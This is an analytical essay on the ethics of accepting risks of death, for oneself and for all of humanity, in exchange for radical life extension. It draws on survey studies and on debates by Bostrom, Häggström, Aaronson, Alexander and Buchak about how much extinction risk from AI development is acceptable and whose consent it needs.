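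Someone who offers a kidney to a stranger is a better model of the woman in the outcome for others, because she has time to think and doctors to explain the danger. *Psychopathy to Altruism* counts anonymous kidney donors among its "zealous altruists" and describes them as putting themselves in harm's way unnecessarily. But whether the risk is unnecessary depends on how much the stranger's life matters to the donor, which is what we are trying to find out. Rand and Epstein mention research showing that kidney donation is more common in parts of the United States where people report greater well-being. This research compares places rather than individual donors, but it doesn't support the suspicion that people accept such risks because they don't much value their own lives.

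*Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* compared extraordinary altruists with other people. The 347 altruists, including 27 Carnegie rescuers, had all risked or sacrificed something significant to help someone. The researchers measured fearlessness and impulsiveness as well as unselfishness, and concluded that it was unselfish traits and ways of making social decisions that distinguished the altruists. The altruists seem to give unusually high weight to a year of a stranger's life (w in the earlier calculation). The comparison doesn't show whether reflection led them to do so, or would lead anyone else to.

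### The experience of old age

Brandt wanted people to picture the consequences of their choices vividly. An 85-year-old in hospital is already experiencing illness and old age, so her answers approximate what people would choose if they were better informed about them. In the study Bostrom cites, Tsevat and colleagues (1998) found that most hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

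We can convert the patients' answers into a maximum acceptable risk of death. If a patient would give up at most one month in 12 for excellent health, then 12 months in her present state are worth at least 11 months of excellent health to her. If she is neither averse to risk nor drawn to it, she should accept at most a 1 in 12 chance (about 8%) of immediate death to spend the year in excellent health.

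The patients placed a high value on more time, even in poor health, which supports one part of the self-interested argument by suggesting that added years would be worth a good deal to Ruth. But by their own account, excellent health would make their lives only about 9% better at most, which weakens another part. Some of the thresholds calculated earlier depend on life in the better future being twice as good, and better health alone is unlikely to achieve that if it makes so little difference to people in hospital.

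The people who made decisions for these patients presumably knew them well and could see how ill they were, but still underestimated how much the patients valued more time. A healthy woman imagining herself at 85 could easily make the same mistake.

A year later, the survivors would give up even less time. They may have learned that life with illness was better than they had feared, or they may have come to want less from life. They may also have been in better health than the patients who died. The later answer corrects the earlier one only if the first explanation is right.

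### Which self people listen to

An idealised self can reason better than the actual person. Dementia creates a similar difference within one person's life, since the earlier self reasons better than the later one. Toomey, Lewis and colleagues used this difference in *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives* to find out which self people think others should obey.

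The final sample was 1,445 Americans, none much older than 50. Each participant considered whether a person who had lost substantial mental abilities should receive treatment for a fatal but treatable illness. Some gave their own wishes, some gave their best friend's, and others read about the wishes of a stranger called Robin. Participants then watched a short nature film, meant to suggest the passage of time, and read that the person was now in their 70s, had Alzheimer's disease and the illness, and wanted the opposite of their earlier wish. The table shows how many participants would follow the later wish.

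| Whose treatment | The person now wants treatment | The person now refuses treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's | 78% | 64% |
| A best friend's | 77% | 63% |
| One's own | 59% | 54% |

A majority sided with the later self in every case, although the earlier self could reason far better. Clear thinking mattered more to participants when the decision was about themselves, since they were more willing to hold their own later self to what they had decided while healthy. Only about half thought they would still be their "true self", meaning who they really were deep down, while 59% to 75%, depending on the case, thought so of the friend or the stranger. In most versions of the story, people who thought the true self had survived were more likely to follow the later wish.

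If people judge an idealised self in the same way, Ruth will want to know whether hers is still recognisably her, as well as how intelligent it is. But the participants only considered someone in decline, and they might have quite different views of someone who had improved.

The result is also less clear because Toomey and colleagues described the patient as generally happy if they now wanted treatment and generally depressed if they now refused it, to keep the stories plausible. Someone who chose to treat the happy patient might have been respecting the patient's wishes, or might just have thought the patient's life was worth saving.

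### What people say about the distant future

Reflection might increase a person's concern for humanity by showing her how good the future could be. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) told some participants that humanity would have an extremely good future if it survived. These participants were more likely to judge extinction uniquely bad, meaning far worse than a catastrophe that part of humanity survives. This fits Johnston's point that a future without worthwhile lives would be no comfort to us. But the participants had to take the good future for granted, while someone facing the real choice would have to decide how likely it was. They also judged only how bad extinction would be, not what they would give up to prevent it.

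In a survey, 403 college-educated Americans first read a passage arguing that future people matter as much as people alive today. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement that people in the distant future matter just as much was 5.79. Their average willingness to pay five percentage points more in tax to benefit only future generations was lower, at 4.25, barely above neutral.

We can translate the tax into a risk of death. Suppose a woman spends everything she earns and would pay an extra 5% of her income for each of her remaining 40 years, or two years' consumption in total. At Jones's valuation, a year of life is worth about six years' consumption, so she would be giving up the equivalent of four months of life. With 40 years left, she would lose the same amount on average from a risk of death of about 0.8%. Someone only just willing to pay the tax should therefore refuse a 2% risk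 for the same benefit, even if she strongly agrees that future people matter.

The participants' reasons are closer to Scheffler's view than to the impersonal one. Among 75 people who strongly hoped that humanity would spread to other solar systems, 28 mentioned survival, and only one said that more people would get to exist. When asked to choose between two equally happy civilisations, 74 people strongly preferred the one with a billion people per generation, and 34 strongly preferred the one with ten billion. But many of those who preferred the smaller one did so because they expected overcrowding or shortages, which the question had ruled out, so they may not have objected to the larger population itself.

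The passage argued for only one side, and the survey had no comparison group that hadn't read it. Some participants may also have agreed because it is awkward to deny that other people matter. An idealised self would also have read the opposing arguments and would have no one to impress, so it might care less about the future than these answers suggest.

### Consequences for the four positions

Anyone who thinks self-interest favours the gamble has to explain why so many people might refuse it. Part of the explanation is that people in the experiments turned down good bets by mistake and accepted them when they reconsidered. The experiments provide no evidence for the more difficult premise, that a person's later centuries would be worth enough to her to justify the risk.

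The case from concern for humanity requires people to care enough about future strangers to risk their lives for them. The Carnegie rescuers show that some people will risk their lives for a stranger in front of them, many with hardly any hesitation. But the lukewarm response to a modest tax suggests that most people care much less about someone who will be born in the year 3000. Their concern could still grow with reflection, a possibility the survey barely tested.

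The Bonn experiment supports one premise of the view that a considered self could refuse, since it suggests that an attitude to risk like Nora's can persist after a person reconsiders it. None of these studies tests Ruth's reason for refusing. Participants could lose money or imaginary retirement income, but nobody had to weigh a longer life against the risk of leaving their children.

Those who doubt that idealisation gives a single answer can point out that the results depended heavily on how researchers presented the conflicts. However, the Cornell students' choices did become a little more alike from one session to the next. These studies can show whose wishes people would follow, but not whether an idealised self has any authority. Even if everyone in the dementia study had sided with the earlier self, Ruth could still ask whether they were right.

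Researchers could test the gamble itself more directly. They could give people Ruth's choice on paper, then the reversed version in which they already live in the better future, and ask whether it makes sense to answer the two differently. They could repeat the questions a month later. If most refusals disappeared once people saw both versions together, researchers could reasonably suspect status quo bias. If people kept refusing both and gave the same reasons each time, it would seem more likely that Cohen's defence of attachment describes what they value.

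## When the risk also falls on other people

If Ruth's operation fails, it kills only Ruth. In the shared-risk case, her husband, her children and everyone else face the same 2% chance of death, and a failure would also mean no later generations. Her decision now depends partly on what she wants for humanity, and she needs some justification for deciding on behalf of people who might refuse.

### How concern for humanity changes sides

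When a woman risks only her own life for other people's future, she should accept a larger risk the more she cares about them. When the risk also falls on them, she could lose that future as well as her life.

Suppose she values all years equally, and the lives of future generations matter to her as much as x extra years of her own. A successful gamble would make their future 10% better, and refusing would leave it as it is. If she risks only her own 40 years and gains no extra years herself, her risk threshold is 0.1x/40, capped at 100%. If success would also give her 1,400 years, but failure would kill everyone, her threshold is

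1 − (40 + x)/(1,400 + 1.1x)

| What future generations are worth to her, in years of her own life | Highest risk to herself alone | Highest risk to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 97% |
| 40 | 10% | 94% |
| 400 | 100% | 76% |
| 4,000 | 100% | 30% |
| 40,000 | 100% | 12% |

A woman with no concern for future generations would risk nothing for them, but would accept a 97% risk of ending humanity for a chance at 1,400 years of life for herself. A woman in the last row would accept certain death for a slightly better future, but would refuse a 15% risk of ending humanity. However much she cares about future generations, the highest risk to humanity she would accept never falls below about 9%, because she still thinks a 10% improvement is worth some danger.

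This reversal occurs only if we count future generations. Other people now alive would gain centuries just as she would, so the threshold stays at 97% if we count only the years of today's eight billion people.

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* (2026), Matthew Barnett argues that if AI systems replaced humanity, it would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but intelligence originating on Earth could still spread across the universe. He therefore regards the disaster as local and short-term rather than astronomical.

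His argument works for someone who wants there to be minds in the future but doesn't care whether they are human. It also requires those minds to have lives worth living, which intelligence alone doesn't guarantee. Scheffler's cancer researcher would take little comfort from it, because her work matters to her partly as a contribution to human life. For someone like her, replacement would destroy most of what x measures.

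The reversal also assumes that humanity will survive if she refuses. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of dying out from other causes, and a successful gamble would remove this danger. Accepting a 2% risk would then raise humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 98%. Concern for future generations would favour the gamble again, unless waiting or some safer project could do the same.

### The exchange under Bostrom's paper

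In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, Habryka and Bostrom disagreed about how much people care about humanity's future. Habryka objected that counting existing people's life-years leaves this concern out. He compared the paper's approach to advising someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing other people to avoid it. He also argued that, under this approach, earlier generations should have gambled everything on extremely tenuous chances of immortality.

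We can test the point about earlier generations with the simplest version of Bostrom's model. Imagine that people in the year 1300 could expect 40 more years, and that an alchemist had an elixir with some risk of killing everyone. If everyone survived, there was a 1% chance that it would give them all 1,400 more years and a 99% chance that it would do nothing. Survivors would live another 53.6 years on average, so under the model the elixir would be worth taking at any risk of extinction up to about 25%. If ten generations in a row had taken a risk that large, humanity's chance of surviving all ten would have been only about 5%. Bostrom could rightly reply that there is much better evidence for what superintelligence could do than there was for an elixir, but that only changes the numbers. Taking the elixir would still have been justified under a rule that counts only the years of people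 alive at the time.

Bostrom replied that if ethics is complicated, we may have to study its elements separately, as he had done with the impersonal view in earlier papers. Another reader pointed out that people often justify AGI research by its benefits to those now alive, so it is useful to know what that justification implies. Habryka didn't object to the method, but he complained that the paper calls surgery the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence without stating the condition this depends on. He is right about that sentence, though the paper also warns that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

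Barnett, who goes by MatthewJBar on Twitter, cited falling birth rates as evidence against strong concern for the distant future. He also observed that political debate is almost entirely about people now alive. Even on climate change, which also affects future people, emissions have kept rising through decades of argument. He concluded that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, so counting only existing people's welfare comes close to what they want.

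Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding human extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy to the end. He was confident that almost any politician would call a world in which nobody could have children extremely catastrophic. But Barnett had already granted that people care somewhat about humanity's future. He argued that this concern would have to be very strong to outweigh their interest in avoiding Alzheimer's disease and keeping their parents alive.

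The table supports him on this point if people value all their years equally. A woman to whom all future generations matter as much as her own remaining life (x = 40) still accepts a 94% risk. But the result depends heavily on how much she values her later centuries. If their value levels off along the steepest curve considered earlier, 1 − exp(−L/40), her threshold is 37% when she has no concern for future generations, 25% when they matter to her as much as her present life, and 13% when they matter ten times as much.

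Much of Barnett's evidence doesn't measure this concern well. A couple who decide against a third child may be thinking about rent, and they know humanity will continue without that child. Someone who keeps driving a petrol car may care a great deal about the climate but realise one car makes almost no difference. Barnett also cites Schubert and colleagues' finding that people don't judge extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. But a person can believe extinction would be terrible without thinking it far worse than a catastrophe that kills most of humanity.

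Better evidence would come from choices in which humanity's future depends on one person's answer. Researchers could ask people how many years of their own lives they would give up to prevent universal infertility. They could then ask what risk of death people would accept for 1,400 healthy years, first if only they faced the risk and then if everyone did. If people accepted the same risk in both cases, that would support Barnett. If they accepted a much lower risk when everyone faced it, that would support Habryka, provided they were thinking of future generations rather than of their children or other people's consent. To learn about considered values, researchers would also have to see whether the answers changed after people heard the best arguments on both sides.

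### The Faust parameter

A person's "Faust parameter" is the highest probability of human extinction that they would accept from AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term, which refers to the scholar of legend who bargained with the devil. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström reports that Aaronson puts his own at 2%. If continuing to develop AI carried a smaller risk than that, Aaronson wouldn't consider the risk of extinction a good enough reason to stop. He argues that many other things threaten to wipe us out even if nobody builds advanced AI, and that the hope that AI could save us from them is worth a 2% risk.

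Aaronson's number therefore depends on estimates as well as values, and better information could change a person's Faust parameter without changing their values. Suppose AI would halve all the other risks of extinction but add a 2% risk of its own. If the other risks add up to 10%, humanity's chance of survival is 90% without AI and about 93% with it. If they add up to only 3%, the chance is 97% without AI and 96.5% with it. Someone who shared Aaronson's values but believed the 3% estimate would need another reason to accept the 2% risk, such as the good AI could do for the survivors.

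Häggström doesn't give an exact threshold for acceptable risk, but he puts it far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the current risk from AI, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages. He considers 10⁻³⁰ too strict because even crossing a street might have a greater chance of setting off a global catastrophe. Others dispute his estimate of the AI risk, but he thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system.

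Häggström considers whether a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone would be acceptable. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 deaths on average, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. If we also count the 10¹⁶ people that Bostrom once estimated might live on Earth in future, the average rises to ten billion. Häggström takes the figure of 8,000 very seriously, but he doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He now sees the ten billion figure as an impractical detour, since a threat to everyone alive today should be reason enough to act.

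His main warning about the Faust parameter is that small risks accumulate. If a company may release one AI model at a 2% risk of extinction, it can presumably do the same with the next model, and so can its competitors. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% after ten releases, 49.3% after 35 and 13% after 100. For the total risk over 35 releases to stay at 2%, each release could carry a risk of at most about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

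The risks may not be independent. If every release were dangerous for the same reason, surviving the first few would be evidence that the later ones were safe, and the total could stay close to 2%. But later models will be more capable, so the danger could grow with each release. This counts against any company that treats a 2% risk as acceptable for each new product, but not against Aaronson's position, because he applies his 2% to AI development as a whole.

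### Betting everything

In *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander responded to Aaronson with an argument based on the Kelly criterion, a rule for gamblers who make many bets and want their money to grow in the long run. Those who follow it stake more when the odds are better, but never stake everything on a bet they could lose.

Suppose a woman has a 75% chance of doubling whatever she stakes. If she stakes all her money ten times in a row, she ends up with 58 times as much on average. But she has a 94% chance of losing everything, and the average is high only because she ends up with 1,024 times her money in the remaining cases. Under the Kelly criterion, she would stake half of what she has each time. She is more likely than not to win at least eight of the ten bets, which would leave her with at least six times what she started with.

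Alexander thinks that most new technologies are like the smaller stakes. If we try ten things like nuclear power and half go badly, some people die in accidents, but the survivors enjoy the benefits of the other half. If we try ten things that each have a 50% chance of killing everyone, humanity has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving. He thinks a favourable bet needs much more justification when losing it would rule out all later bets. He doesn't conclude that we should never take such a risk, and he agrees with Aaronson that it would be depressing if nobody ever tried to build AI.

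This argument separates the risk people share from the outcome they enjoy. Ruth will die in about 40 years even if she refuses the gamble, and Bostrom's heart patient has even less time. Humanity has no expected age of death, because new people replace those who die, and it may last a very long time if nothing destroys it. So a gamble could make sense for every mortal person and still be a poor one for humanity. How poor depends on the other threats to humanity's survival, and this is where Aaronson would disagree.

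### The driver who asks

Häggström opens his paper with an example in which you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and you decline.

Häggström compares the taxi driver's case with OpenAI's decision, still pending when he wrote, about whether to release GPT-5. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model, far more lives are at stake, and the driver, unlike OpenAI, asks the people he would put at risk. Häggström thinks all three differences give the company more reason for restraint than the driver has.

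The size of the stakes is the least convincing of the three, because the possible benefits are larger too. For someone with 40 years left, a 1% risk of death shortens life by about 146 days on average. Accepting that risk to save five minutes would be absurd, but it wouldn't be absurd if everyone who survived the jump gained centuries of healthy life. Suppose the driver offered you that, and you accepted but your sister refused. However good the bet is, he should let her out of the car before he jumps. In the shared-risk case, people who refuse have no way to avoid the risk.

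People have taken possible risks with other people's lives before without asking them. During the Second World War, physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström recounts that three of them examined the problem and found ignition very unlikely, but thought further work was highly desirable. The project carried out its first test in July 1945 anyway. The danger turned out not to be real, but the people who approved the test didn't know that.

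In medicine, the usual safeguard is informed consent. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whose argument Häggström summarises, pointed out a dilemma in extending it to large projects. If everyone affected has a veto, hardly any project that affects many people can go ahead. Even if only one person in a million refused, 8,000 people in a population of eight billion could each stop the project. If people have no veto, the arrangement "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", which Hansson would not call informed consent.

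Letting one person veto a risky project can also harm people. Consider a man of 85 who would gladly accept a 2% risk of death for everyone in exchange for the chance to be young again. If a healthy woman of 30 can block the project, he will probably be dead within a decade, and he might ask why her refusal should count for more than his acceptance. One answer is that her refusal leaves him to die of old age, while a failed gamble would kill her, and most people think killing someone is harder to justify than failing to save someone. Bostrom allows for something like this when he says that killing people by lottery may differ from letting technology proceed. But this answer has limits, because few people would let a single refusal block a cure for ageing if the risk to others were one in a trillion.

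Häggström would replace individual consent with democratic consent, which would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. In *Full speed ahead!*, his response to Bostrom's paper, he accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a blanket ban. He proposes requiring the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

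A majority vote is easier to defend for ordinary risks than for this one. People who lose a vote on a power station can campaign to close it later, and the state can compensate anyone the station harms. After extinction there would be no later vote and nobody to compensate. If 60% of people accepted the gamble, the other 40%, about 3.2 billion people, would be exposed to it against their will. Young children and future generations couldn't vote at all. These are good reasons to require more than a bare majority, but we can't work out from them how large the majority should be.

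Häggström suspects that the public would accept very little risk. He expects that if you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would be worth the prospect of living to 1,000, they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. This is his guess, not a survey result, and people who dismiss a strange question haven't necessarily considered the gamble and refused it.

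Researchers could learn more from surveys, but only by asking several questions. Someone who gives 0% as the highest acceptable risk of extinction may mean that no benefit could justify the gamble, or may distrust whoever would be running it. Someone who gives 5% may be thinking only of their own death. Researchers would have to ask respondents about the same risk to themselves alone and to everyone, and explain how likely people are to die without the gamble. They would also have to ask whether a majority should be allowed to impose the gamble on those who refused, which is the question most relevant to consent.

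### Consent from idealised selves

If real people can't all agree to the risk, perhaps it would be enough that their idealised selves would. Häggström anticipates a similar argument. A defender of rapid development could claim that people are confused about their true preferences, which are much closer to Bostrom's calculations, and that going ahead would therefore respect those preferences. Häggström calls this paternalism. He doesn't object to all paternalism, but he rejects a form that would try to give people longer lives at a 95% risk of killing them all.

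The surgeon with a perfect record of prediction would have been wrong to operate on Ruth after she refused, even though he knew she would accept on reflection. It is hard to see why her refusal should count for less because eight billion other people would share the risk. The argument from idealised selves is also weaker here because nobody has the surgeon's record of prediction, and the people most eager to say what humanity would want on reflection may be those who hope to build the technology.

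Even perfect predictions might not help, because people's limits could still differ after reflection. Suppose that on reflection Ruth would accept a shared risk of up to 1.4%, while Nora would accept no more than 0.1%. If the gamble needs the consent of every idealised self, the limit for these two is 0.1%, and the limit for everyone is whatever the most cautious person on Earth would accept after reflection. Each idealised self would then have the veto that Hansson described. This difficulty would disappear only if fully rational people would all agree, as Smith hopes, and nobody knows whether they would.

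Ruth's idealised self might also accept a 1% risk for herself but refuse to impose it on Nora, because respect for other people's choices is one of her considered values. So we couldn't infer from her willingness to have the operation that she would consent to the shared risk. We would have to ask about that risk separately.

Idealisation is more useful for checking a vote than for replacing one. Suppose 70% of people vote to accept because the developers have told them the risk is 2%, when the developers' own estimate is 50%. Those voters haven't given informed consent, any more than a volunteer whose surgeon hasn't told her the real risk. We can know this without a theory of the perfect reflective self.

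We can only estimate what future generations would want, as with an unconscious patient. If humanity would otherwise survive, people born in 2300 would have good reason to be glad that we had refused to risk extinction to extend our own lives. On a strict person-affecting view, though, they have no claim on us.

### Whose attitude to risk should count

People who agree about the odds and the value of each outcome can still disagree about whether to take the gamble, as Nora's case shows. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a theory in which caution like Nora's can be rational. On the standard theory, a 98% chance of the better outcome adds 98% of the improvement over the worse one to the gamble's value. Buchak's theory allows a person to give the improvement less weight. If the better outcome has probability q, the improvement is multiplied by r(q), where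 the function r represents the person's attitude to risk.

Suppose that r(q) = qᵏ, so that a higher k means more caution and k = 1 is the standard theory. If Nora values all years equally, 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much to her as 40. With k = 2, she should accept any risk up to 83%. She would need a k of about 176 to refuse a risk of 2%. If the better future is worth only twice her present life, a k of 35 is enough. Her attitude to risk can therefore explain her refusal without a mistake about the odds, but it must be extreme unless she also places a fairly modest value on the extra years.

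Nora can live by that attitude when only her own life is at stake, but to choose for other people, we need a principle about whose attitude to use. In *Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak suggests that we should use the other person's own attitude if we know it, and otherwise the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, a babysitter who doesn't know whether the parents allow their daughter to climb trees should keep her on the ground. If the parents would have allowed it, the girl has missed an afternoon's fun, which is much easier to excuse than a broken arm from a risk they would never have allowed.

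The principle is harder to apply to eight billion people whose attitudes differ. Suppose that five people would accept shared risks of up to 1%, 2%, 5%, 30% and 97%. The most cautious person would set the limit at 1%, a majority vote would set it at 5%, and averaging would set it at 27%. The limit also depends on which attitudes count as "reasonable". If a k of 176 counts, almost no large project could satisfy the most cautious person, but excluding it would mean disregarding Nora's considered attitude.

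Distinguishing idiosyncratic attitudes from shared ones may help. A mother who loves free climbing may risk her own life on a cliff, but she shouldn't take her six-year-old up without a rope. A father who is terrified of needles shouldn't deny his son a vaccine. Both attitudes could survive reflection, but they are poor grounds for deciding what happens to someone else, because the other person has no reason to share them. By the same reasoning, a company's founder can't justify exposing everyone to a 2% risk by pointing out that he has always been bold.

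The same reasoning gives Nora's caution less authority over others, but she still has some claim. She asks only that nobody expose her to a danger, while the founder wants to expose other people to it. A driver with one nervous passenger should slow down for her, however unusual her nerves are. If she were on a coach with 50 people who needed to get to hospital, the driver should still take her nerves into account, but not set the speed by them alone.

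Caution does not always favour keeping humanity going, either. In *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?* (The Monist, 2024), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that people who give bad possibilities extra weight may have to prefer extinction, because a long future could be full of misery. Suppose the future has a 90% chance of being worth 100 and a 10% chance of being worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. Survival then has an expected value of 80, but a person with k = 7 values it at −100 + 0.9⁷ × 200, or about −4, and so prefers extinction. Nora needed far more caution than this to refuse the operation.

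Very few people would accept that conclusion, and even fewer would let someone act on it. This is a strong objection to deciding everyone's future by the most cautious attitude to risk. It also suggests that consent matters independently of attitudes to risk, because someone who wanted to end humanity to spare it from possible misery would need everyone's agreement at least as much as someone who wanted to gamble with it.

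In practice, the boldest person may decide, rather than the most cautious. If each of the five people above could launch the technology alone, the one who accepts a 97% risk would launch first, whatever the others wanted. Binder warns in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk of extinction, because selfish actors should be willing to take larger gambles. A developer who accepts a risk of up to 50% would hold back a system with a 60% chance of killing everyone, but would launch it if somebody gave him a technique that lowered the chance to 45%.
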